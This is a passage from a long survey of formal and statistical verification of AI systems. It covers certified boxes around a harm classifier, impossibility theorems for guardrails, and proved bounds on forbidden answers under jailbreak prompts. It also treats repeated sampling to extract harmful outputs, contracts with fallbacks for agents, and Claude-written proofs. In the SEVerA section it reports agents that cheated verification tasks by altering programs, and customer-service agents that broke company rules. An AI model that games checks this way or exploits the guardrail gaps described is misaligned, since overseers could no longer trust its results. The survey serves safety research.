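They conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wider area. Part of the explanation may be that the larger model has more directions. To land in the box, a new example must stay within the extremes of the earlier 9,900 examples in every direction. Its chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in any one direction is 2 in 9,901. Over 4,096 directions that comes to 0.83 new extremes on average, and if the directions were independent, only about 44% of new examples would land in the box. The smallest version of GPT-2 has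 768 directions, and the same calculation gives 86%, close to what they found. Llama's figure is still lower than this predicts. Fitting the axes to the 9,900 examples could explain some of the difference, because the box then fits those examples more tightly than new ones.

Suppose Llama's box had passed. In the inequality for combining proof and testing, the assumption is that a harmful prompt lands in the box, and it fails 77% of the time:

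$$P(\text{harmful prompt gets through}) \le 0.77 + 0$$

The ordinary test is far more informative. Llama's classifier caught all 100 harmful examples, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate, or somewhat more because the threshold was set partly using the same examples.

Bigger boxes would not solve this. The head is a weighted sum, so the classifier flags exactly the points on one side of a flat boundary, and anyone with the weights already knows where that boundary is. Every certified box lies entirely on the flagged side, so any harmful prompt that gets past the classifier is outside all of them. Whether a harmful prompt gets past depends on where the transformer maps it, and the proof doesn't cover the transformer.

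The robot safety module in FEARL also sat behind a large unverified network, but its rules concerned distance readings from a separate sensor, which the guardrail lacks. *BarrierSteer* (2026) intervenes more actively, using control barrier functions like those on the F-16 to steer a language model's internal state towards a safe set. It has the same difficulty, because the safe set is learned from labelled examples and the barrier can only be as good as that training.

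A box can also contain harmless prompts. GPT-2's single box held a large share of the harmless test examples, and a classifier that passed verification on that box would have to block all of them.

### Points that match no text

Most points in a box don't correspond to any text, because a box contains infinitely many points and a model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) call the unreachable points holes, in a different sense from the holes in a certificate. They prove that adding a steering vector to a model's internal state almost surely produces a state that matches no prompt.

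A certificate for a box covers every point in it, including any that real prompts produce. But a counterexample may be a point that no prompt can produce. It could still be a warning, because a real prompt that lands close enough to it will also get a low score. Finding out requires searching for such a prompt.

The claim by Kezins and colleagues that it is fundamentally impossible to turn a counterexample back into text is too strong for points that do come from text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different final states in models of the same general type as GPT-2 and Llama. In principle, one could therefore recover the prompt by trying them all. But their fast recovery method needs the internal state at every position in the text, and they leave recovery from the final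 state alone to future work.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in a journal article (Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*) and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic without also proving falsehoods. If the announcement is right, no formal guarantee for a finite set of guardrails can cover every adversarial prompt, though narrower guarantees may still be possible.

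Vassilev starts from these premises:

- A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
- Prompts can have any length, so there are infinitely many.
- The guardrail's rules forbid infinitely many of them.

The proof then uses statements of the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so for any *n* the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

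Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. Then a program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and print the corresponding prompt. Most of that program is the same for every *n*. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, storing the number one million adds only about 20 more. So a program of roughly 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can print. Because this is a contradiction, the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

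This argument goes back to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and is valid, but the unprovable fact is about the length of computer programs. A filter can block a prompt without determining the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any set of rules, but the proof doesn't justify that step. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the rules block. A filter that blocks every prompt meets all three premises, yet no prompt can get past it. Such a filter is useless, so a valid version of the theorem has to require that the filter let harmless text through.

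Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems with finite context windows, but the extension uses the same kind of statement and so has the same gap. A perfect filter for a finite set of prompts also exists in principle, as a table with the right answer for each prompt. No one could build this table, because with 100,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) and a window of a million tokens, there are about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ prompts.

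Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, restates the argument in a form that makes the gap easier to see. Hasan concludes that some complying instances are impossible to certify, but the theorem concerns the combined statement that an instance complies with a policy *and* that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs it. If a policy permits everything, compliance is trivial to prove for every instance, yet the combined statement remains unprovable because of its second half.

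### What the impossibility results rule out

A more careful theorem also includes the requirement to let harmless text through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that a language model could output any finite string. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that some program can always tell correctly whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action when run is not, if the programs can be of any kind. For an undecidable rule, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

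Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example of an undecidable case in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that could clear every safe program would have to settle this conjecture and many other mathematical questions.

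Neither theorem conflicts with a guarantee for a region. The claim "the classifier flags every point in this box" concerns one box and one set of weights, and a short sum is enough to check it. The guarantee doesn't require the classifier to be right about the infinitely many prompts outside the box, or even about whether the prompts inside it are harmful. Amer and colleagues make the same point about verified operating-system kernels, whose proofs each concern one program. The boxes in *Beyond Red-Teaming* failed because of low-scoring examples and the geometry of high dimensions, neither of which is related to Gödel's work.

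The theorems also don't show how often a filter makes mistakes. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, though there may be no general method for finding it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are atypical and come from adversaries. This finding offers little reassurance about guardrails, which are there to stop adversaries.

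NIST advises continuing to red-team, updating the guardrails when someone finds a new weakness, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. This advice is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it. Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, rather than demanding that a system never output something harmful. Some researchers instead bound how often the language model itself gives a forbidden answer.

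Exact enforcement is easier when the rule is about actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions, provided that it observes every action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do or interpret text. But if writing files is permitted and the harm lies in a file's content, the monitor still has to classify the text.

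## Proved bounds on how often a language model gives a forbidden answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model begins with "Sure" 10% of the time and follows it with "thing" in 40% of those cases, its answer starts with "Sure thing" 4% of the time.

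For any prompt there is therefore an exact probability that the answer complies with a rule:

$$P = \sum_{y \text{ complies}} P(y)$$

The full sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than $10^{165}$ possible answers of 32 tokens. But a few answers often hold most of the probability, and adding up only those puts bounds on *P*.

This approach avoids the main difficulty of verifying large networks, which is bounding what a network does over a range of inputs. Because the prompt is fixed, a verifier can run the model and read off its probabilities. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition.

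### Searching the tree of answers

Suppose a search has found complying answers with a total probability of 62% and violating answers with a total of 5%. The other 33% is unexplored. The chance of compliance is then at least 62%, which assumes all the unexplored answers violate the rule, and at most 95%, which assumes they all comply.

BEAVER narrows this range by exploring the most probable answers first. Partial answers form a tree, in which each branch adds one token. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds the new branches. A program called the *judge* checks whether each finished answer breaks the rule. The search ends when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

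In a toy example from the paper, a user asks for a list of all files in a directory and the model replies with a command. The rule forbids deleting files (`rm`), changing permissions (`chmod`) and touching the password file. The first run shows that the reply starts with `ls` 60% of the time, `echo` 15% and `rm` 12%, with a few rarer openings. With a tolerance of 8%, the search goes like this:

| Model runs so far | Answers settled | Bounds on compliance |
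|---|---|---|
| 3 | `ls -la` (30%) and `ls` (18%) comply | 48% to 100% |
| 7 | `echo ~` (10%) complies | 58% to 100% |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` (9%) violates | 58% to 91% |

BEAVER could have discarded the whole `rm` branch at once, because a command that starts with `rm` breaks the rule whatever comes next. Doing this for both `rm` and `chmod` saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 83%. The shortcut is valid only when nothing later in the answer can undo a violation.

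The start of an answer is usually not enough to show that the whole answer complies, because one that begins with a harmless `ls` may still go on to name the password file. So it is easier to prove that a prompt is risky than that it is safe.

Suresh and colleagues prove that exploring the most probable branch first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible runs. But the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved branch, and many such branches can add up to much more than the tolerance. In the toy example, a tolerance of 8% left 33% of the probability unresolved.

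### Results on five models

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, measured how often four models solved symbolic maths problems. Using at most 100 runs per problem, BEAVER proved that Qwen3-4B's average chance of a correct answer was between 34.3% and 35.6%.

A later revision tests five models against three rules. The rules forbid revealing an email address from the Enron corpus (a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails), writing code that a pattern-matching tool recognises as insecure, and writing text that a trained classifier scores as toxic. Suresh and colleagues used 300 prompts per rule, with added instructions meant to provoke a violation. They call a prompt *risky* if the bounds prove that the chance of a violation is above 10%, *safe* if they prove it is below 10%, and *open* otherwise.

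| Model | Risky prompts out of 300: email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 103 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 117 | 281 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 120 | 262 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 97 | 93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 155 | 279 |

Because the prompts are attacks, these counts don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

BEAVER needed an average of 19 model runs for an email prompt, 538 for a toxicity prompt and 1,139 for a code prompt. Each model ran on one high-end graphics processor, or two for the largest. BEAVER processed 300 code prompts in less than half an hour by working on 32 at once.

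The bounds were much tighter for some rules than for others. On email addresses, the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points for every model. On code, it was about 25 points for Qwen3-4B, and 143 of the 300 prompts remained unresolved. Making the tolerance ten times smaller resolved some of these prompts but took five to seven times as many runs.

Suresh and colleagues compare BEAVER with a verifier that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This baseline keeps drawing the same high-probability answers, so on email addresses it needed about 13 times as many runs as BEAVER. On toxicity, it used four times as many runs but proved only 4 prompts risky for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while BEAVER proved 93.

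Normally, though, people count the violations in a set of random answers and calculate a confidence interval. With the budget of runs that BEAVER used on a code prompt, Qwen3-4B could generate about 35 answers of 32 tokens. These would give a 95% interval between 10 and 35 points wide, depending on the number of violations, which is not clearly worse than the 25 points between BEAVER's bounds. On an email prompt, the same budget is enough for only one full-length answer, which is too little to conclude much from, while BEAVER's bounds were 0.4 points apart. The tree search therefore has a large advantage when a few short answers hold most of the probability, and perhaps none when the probability is spread out.

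### Counting harmful answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the *Clopper–Pearson confidence interval*. A tester draws *n* independent answers to one prompt, and a judge counts the harmful ones. The interval excludes any rate of harmful answers that would give a count at least this high, or at least this low, less than a 2.5% chance of occurring. If the judge finds no harmful answers, the lower end is zero and the upper end is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$. For large *n* the upper end is about 3.7/*n*, which is higher than the 3/*n* rule gives because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

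The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew fresh answers, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true rate. Any one interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the tester who computed it can't tell which.

Nazeri and colleagues allowed only about 1,000 tokens per test. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about making an explosive, they saw no harmful answer, but the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers was about 26%, which corresponds to a sample of just 12 answers.

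The main contribution is a way to raise the lower bound above zero. The method records the model's internal state on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and uses the difference between the two averages as a "harmful" direction. A tree search then favours partial answers that are probable and for which the model's internal state points in that direction. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a deterministic lower bound on the harm rate. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less of this probability, but the bound is still correct.

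With Phi-4, the search found that harmful answers followed from an odd opening token, which was improbable but always among the top ten. Developers can use such answers to train the model further. In one setting, the lower bound for Phi-4 was $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$, or one answer in 44 trillion. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound was about one in 2.4 million and the statistical upper bound was about one in 19. The lower bound proves that a harmful answer is possible, but the wide gap between the two bounds leaves its frequency almost completely unknown.

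When harmful answers are common, plain sampling gives a far better lower bound than the tree search. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and 10% of the sampled answers counted as harmful. The lower end of the confidence interval was 2.7%, while the tree search proved a lower bound of only $6 \times 10^{-16}$.

Suresh and colleagues reimplemented this search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per rule, using two models. The search proved 12 and 13 code prompts risky, against 19 and 18 for BEAVER, and 6 and 20 toxicity prompts, against 8 and 47. The comparison favours BEAVER somewhat, because it tests only for harm rates above 10% and the search is meant for rare harms. But BEAVER can also prove prompts safe, which the search cannot do because it adds up only harmful answers.

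### Deterministic and statistical guarantees

If BEAVER's assumptions hold, its bounds are right for all 300 prompts, whereas separate 95% intervals for each prompt could be wrong for up to 15 of them on average. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives an example of a related statistical method in which each certificate was allowed a 20% chance of being wrong, and 3 of 89 were.

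However, when a tester sees no harmful answers, raising the confidence in the same upper bound from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about four times as many answers. At that point a mistake in the judge or the software is probably a bigger worry than bad luck in the sampling, so a deterministic bound adds less than one might expect. Sampling also works on a model behind a commercial interface, whereas BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities.

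BEAVER's results aren't perfectly repeatable either. Two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the computed probabilities varied slightly. This variation probably comes from the same rounding problem that affects verified networks. *LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research, describes a system that removes such variation by replaying tokens with a fixed order of calculation and correcting any that differ.

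The bounds also apply only to the method of picking tokens assumed in the verification. Suresh and colleagues mostly assumed that tokens are sampled from the model's raw probabilities. When they instead assumed that the software always picks the most probable token, the number of code prompts proved safe for Qwen3-4B rose from 53 to 215, and the number proved risky fell from 103 to 85. Developers should therefore verify the model with the settings they will deploy.

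### Unseen prompts and repeated attempts

Nazeri and colleagues leave claims about untested prompts to future work. Suresh and colleagues use random sampling to make such a claim. They built 4,096 code prompts from 32 coding tasks and a collection of jailbreak instructions, and drew 300 at random. BEAVER proved 103 of these risky for Qwen3-4B, so with 95% confidence it would prove between 29% and 40% of the whole set risky. The true share of risky prompts could be much higher, because BEAVER left 143 of the 300 undecided and any of those may also be risky.

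*Lumos* (2025) uses the same kind of interval to certify how often a system behaves well over a distribution of prompts. Both results cover only prompts drawn from the distribution used, and users may write others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request, without any attempt at an attack, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also use a measured sample to estimate the average and worst risk on unseen requests, but these estimates carry no guarantee.

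The problem disappears if there are few enough inputs to check them all, but a chatbot has too many. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) studied a small model that plans how to manufacture a part, given one of only 7,840 possible descriptions. They took a version trained on half of these descriptions and checked all 2,744 that they had kept for testing. For each one, they proved that the model had at least a 90% chance of producing a complete plan with its steps in the right order.

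Even for a prompt that BEAVER proves safe, the chance of a violation may be almost 10%. Someone who asks 20 times could then get at least one violation with a probability of up to

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Angell and colleagues show that sampling a model many times makes it much more likely to give at least one harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the software always took the most probable token, the model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

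To prove that a harm rate is below one in 10,000, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.01% of the probability unresolved. On code prompts for Qwen3-4B, an average of about 15% remained unresolved after 6,000 runs. The method can show that a model often breaks a rule, but it is far from showing that violations are rare enough for a model with millions of users.

### Long answers and conversations

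BEAVER's tests stop after 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence, and those of Nazeri and colleagues stop after 128. A model that is likely to write insecure code within 32 tokens is at least as likely to do so in a longer answer, so a proof of risk also holds for longer answers. A proof of safety covers only the length tested, because a violation may come later.

Simply raising the limit would not help much. If the most probable next token always had a probability of 90%, even the most probable partial answer would have a probability below 0.1% after 66 tokens. That is the tolerance BEAVER uses on the code and toxicity tasks, so the search would stop there and leave longer answers unresolved.

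Refusals already cause this problem, because a model can word a refusal in many ways. Suresh and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each prompt and computed bounds for the answer that followed each one. A Qwen3 model's reasoning on toxicity prompts ended with a decision to refuse in 301 cases, and BEAVER proved only one of those answers safe.

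The result can also depend on the reasoning the model samples before it answers. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 of 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others. A bound on the final answer is therefore deterministic only for a given sample of reasoning, and any claim about the prompt as a whole is statistical.

In a conversation, a bound on the first answer doesn't cover the second, because each turn creates a new prompt that includes whatever the user has just written.

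### When the judge is wrong

All of these bounds concern answers that the judge flags, and a judge can be crude. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of words. When the request was for ways to rob a bank, the list included "fire", "gun" and "tunnel". This list would flag a refusal that mentions guns and miss a workable plan that avoids the listed words.

They also allow a trained classifier or a human as the judge, but their tree search assumes that once an answer is harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. A classifier might flag the opening of an answer, then accept the whole answer once it turns out to be a joke. The search would already have counted that branch as harmful, so the lower bound could be too high. For toxicity, BEAVER avoids this by defining a violation as any answer with an opening part that scores as toxic.

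If testers know how often the judge misses harm, they can correct for it. Let *u* be a proved upper bound on the chance that the judge flags an answer, and let *m* be the share of harmful answers that it misses. The judge flags at least the other 1 − *m* of the harmful answers, so

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le \frac{u}{1-m}$$

With *u* at 5% and *m* at 20%, the chance of a harmful answer is at most 6.25%. If the judge misses 90% of harmful answers, the bound rises to 50%.

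Only testing can supply *m*. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses labelled examples and the Clopper–Pearson method to bound how many attacks a language model misses when it acts as the judge. That bound assumes that future attacks resemble the labelled ones. For the correction above, testers would need the miss rate on the answers this particular model gives. The corrected bound would be statistical even if *u* came from BEAVER. Testers can skip the correction when a program can decide the rule exactly, for example by looking up an email address in a list.

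## Programs written by a model and checked by a prover

If a program can check an answer exactly, nobody has to trust the model that produced it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A formal proof can likewise be very hard to find, but a small program called the *kernel* can check that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules.

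Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, which wastes only computing time. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, yet Lean's developers declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Lean's kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

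A model can also cheat by declaring a false axiom, even if every step of its proof is valid. Proof languages let authors declare axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, and a false one can make anything provable. Reviewers therefore check which axioms a proof uses. When Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, Anthropic showed it to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who confirmed that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

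### A contract with a fallback

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this asymmetry to AI agents. Its agents are programs that call language models, small neural networks and other tools. A language model called the planner writes each agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the user supplies the specification. The program is hard to verify because its behaviour depends on the models it calls. Nobody can verify a large language model, and further training would change it anyway.

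The planner therefore gives every model call a *contract*, which states what must be true of the call's inputs and what must then be true of its output. At run time, a wrapper enforces the contract:

1. It asks the model for an output and checks it against the contract.
2. If the output passes, the wrapper returns it.
3. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
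4. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a *fallback*, an ordinary program that contains no learned component and that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract.

An output can leave the wrapper only by passing the check or by coming from the fallback. Either way it meets the contract, so

$$\Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, G_\theta(x)) \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and all parameters } \theta$$

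Here Φ is the condition on the inputs, Ψ the condition on the output, and $G_\theta$ the wrapped model with parameters θ. The proof doesn't depend on what the model does, but it requires a condition that a program can evaluate on a concrete output. Banerjee and colleagues therefore don't allow contracts with phrases like "for all numbers".

One of their contracts asks a neural network for a number between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The fallback takes the last rejected number *y* and returns

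$$\min(\max(l, y),\, u)$$

The program takes the maximum of the network's output and *l*, then the minimum of that number and *u*. If *l* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.8, it replaces an output of 2.7 with 0.8 and an output of −3 with 0.5. The maximum is never below *l*, and neither is *u*, so the result can't be below *l*. Taking the minimum keeps it from exceeding *u*.

The planner used this contract in a program that had to recover a formula from noisy data. The true formula was $\sqrt{1.23x}$. The user's specification said only that, for non-negative *x*, the answer must be at least $x^{0.8}$ when *x* is at most 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ when *x* is at least 1. One candidate was a straight line, *ax* + *b*, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Dafny could not verify it, and rightly so, because the network might choose zero for both. Another candidate was

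$$y = a\,x^d, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \quad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8$$

Between 0 and 1, lowering the power makes the result larger, so $x^d$ is at least $x^{0.8}$. Above 1, raising the power makes it larger, so $x^d$ is at least $x^{0.5}$, which is $\sqrt{x}$. Multiplying by *a* can't make the result smaller. The program therefore meets its specification for every *a* and *d* that the contracts allow, and training can adjust them to find the best values without violating the specification. Training produced *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

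As with the F-16 filter, engineers don't have to verify anything again after retraining.

The user doesn't have to trust the planner's contracts either. If a contract is too weak, Dafny can't use it to prove the user's specification, and the planner has to try again. If a contract is too strict, the agent will use the fallback too often and perform poorly, but it will still be safe.

The main risk to usefulness is relying on the fallback. Suppose a model meets its contract on 30% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the wrapper allows five. The fallback then takes over in $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of calls. If training raises the model's success rate to 80%, the fallback takes over in about 0.03% of calls. Banerjee and colleagues therefore reward the model during training for meeting its contracts as well as for doing the task.

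### What the proof takes for granted

SEVerA's guarantee assumes that the library functions satisfy their contracts and that the axioms about them are true. Banerjee and colleagues leave checking these assumptions to others. This gap matters because one of the axioms printed in the paper is false. It states that, for any *x* up to 1, a higher power never gives a larger result. This holds for *x* between 0 and 1 but fails for −1, since (−1)² is 1 and (−1)¹ is −1. The formula program is still correct because its specification covers only non-negative *x*. But a verifier that had this axiom and could evaluate (−1)² could derive a contradiction, and from that prove any program correct.

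As with verified neural networks, the proof is about exact numbers, but the running code uses floating-point numbers, which include a "not a number" value that fails every comparison. If that value occurs, the fallback may not return a number between *l* and *u*, depending on how the code implements the minimum and maximum.

### SEVerA's results

Banerjee and colleagues report no violations on any of their four tasks. This follows from the proof as long as the assumptions hold, so it isn't much of an experimental finding. By contrast, in earlier work that the paper cites, unconstrained customer-service agents broke company rules, such as those on refunds, in 68% to 76% of interactions.

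SEVerA's agents were still useful. On HumanEvalDafny, an agent has to add annotations that help Dafny verify a program. Some agents had cheated on this kind of task by changing the program to make it easier to verify, for example by altering a variable's starting value. SEVerA's specification forbids any change except added annotations. Its agent got 97.0% of the programs verified, against 86.9% for the best alternative. On GSM-Symbolic, where the agent turns word problems into mathematical expressions, SEVerA scored 66.0%, against 44.7% for the best method that forces a model to follow a grammar as it writes.

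The last comparison uses the airline part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. SEVerA passed 52.6% of the tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and beat an agent that used a different rule-enforcement method and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that advantage may come from training, since SEVerA can tune an open model but not one behind a commercial interface.

The proved requirements are rather weak. An agent that returned every Dafny program unchanged, as the fallback does, would satisfy the first specification. On the airline tasks, the agent always obeyed the rules but still failed almost half the time. The evidence that the agent is useful comes from ordinary benchmarks, because the proof covers only what it must never do.

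### Proofs for 123 libraries

A SEVerA agent still calls a learned model whenever it runs. A model can also write a proof about ordinary software just once, and the software then runs without any model.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project of this kind with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

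The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each comes with fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to the library and report any crash. Claude turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the theorem for each of the 239 entry points is that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The kernel of Rocq, one of the theorem provers that worked with Vehicle, checked the proofs.

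The theorems cover machine code, as seL4's do on some processors, but they depend on many assumptions about the machine. The proofs model each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. The Ethereum Foundation, which has its own verification project for RISC-V, treats the written description of the processor's instructions as the ultimate source of truth, so an error in the description would carry over into the theorems.

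Most laptops and phones have x86 or ARM processors, so they run different machine code compiled from the same source. A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the other versions, since most memory errors come from the source code, but it isn't a proof about them. It also doesn't cover a program that uses the library from several threads at once.

The search for proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs, and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes several of them. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory, much like the overflow in binary search. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzzer would hardly ever try. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML-reading library. Claude fixed bugs itself, then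 wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

### What "no crash" leaves out

Taking the specifications from fuzz tests was sensible because people had already written the tests for their own purposes, so Claude didn't have to guess what the libraries were for. Anthropic is publishing the specifications that Claude couldn't prove, previously unpublished parts of the trusted base, and the proofs for code that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

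The no-crash property is weak, since an image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy it. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, sorts most bugs in libraries such as OpenSSL into memory errors, wrong results, and leaks through side channels such as timing. The no-crash theorems cover memory errors. They catch a wrong result only if it causes a crash or violates an assertion, and they don't address timing.

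This weakness is more serious because Claude is allowed to change the code. A patch could remove a crash by disabling the feature that caused it, and the theorem would still hold for the patched library. Someone has to run the library's ordinary tests or read the patch to find out whether the library still works as intended.

### The falling cost of proofs

Formal verification used to take so much work that few people attempted it. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Claude wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries in a few weeks.

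Other projects report similar changes. Category, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It now expects that AI agents could do over 95% of such a proof. Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

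In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page, to put OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate is very rough, and the comparison is between hours of human work and hours on the clock, during which many computers may have been running. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the saving in human time would still be enormous.

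When proofs take little work to write and repair, software that changes often becomes worth verifying. A proof that took a year to write is little use for a library that releases a new version every month. If a model can repair the proof overnight, the developers can keep the guarantee up to date.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

With proofs this long, people can realistically read only the specification. Writing it can also be the hardest part, as the cryptography company Succinct found when it used Claude to verify a protocol. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude could generate the proofs with little supervision because the proof checker rejected wrong ones. The trusted definitions and statements took more effort, and the team reviewed them by placing the Lean theorems next to the English ones from its paper.

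The work exposed an error in the paper, which claimed that one protocol leaked no information when it could leak a negligible amount. Attempting a proof tends to catch this kind of mistake, because a specification that claims too much is false and so can't be proved. It doesn't reveal when a specification claims too little, because the weaker claim is still true and usually easier to prove.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic bugs, which make software break its own rules, often without crashing it. One method was to attempt an informal proof that the code was correct. This found 8 of the bugs when the model had to work out what the code should do, and all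 21 when the researchers supplied the property that each bug violated. The comparison is slightly unfair because naming the violated property also hints at where the bug is, and developers who write a specification don't know in advance which part of it matters.

Models are getting better at inferring the intended behaviour. When reviewing the code without being given the property, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models had memorised many of the older bugs from their training data, which explains some of the improvement. But among the nine bugs that no model recognised, the number found still rose from zero to five.

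The safest specification is one taken from something people already trust. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that Theorem built for its textbook translation, which generates the specification automatically from the original Rocq code. Any valid translation has to match the original, so nobody needs to write a separate requirement for each statement. The same approach could work when developers rewrite an old program in a safer language or make it faster without changing what it does, though it would also preserve the old program's bugs.

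New software often has no such original. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. A language model can draft the specification from a plain-language description, but if it misinterprets the description, the kernel will still accept a valid proof that the program meets the incorrect specification.

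## A verified rule checker around a coding agent

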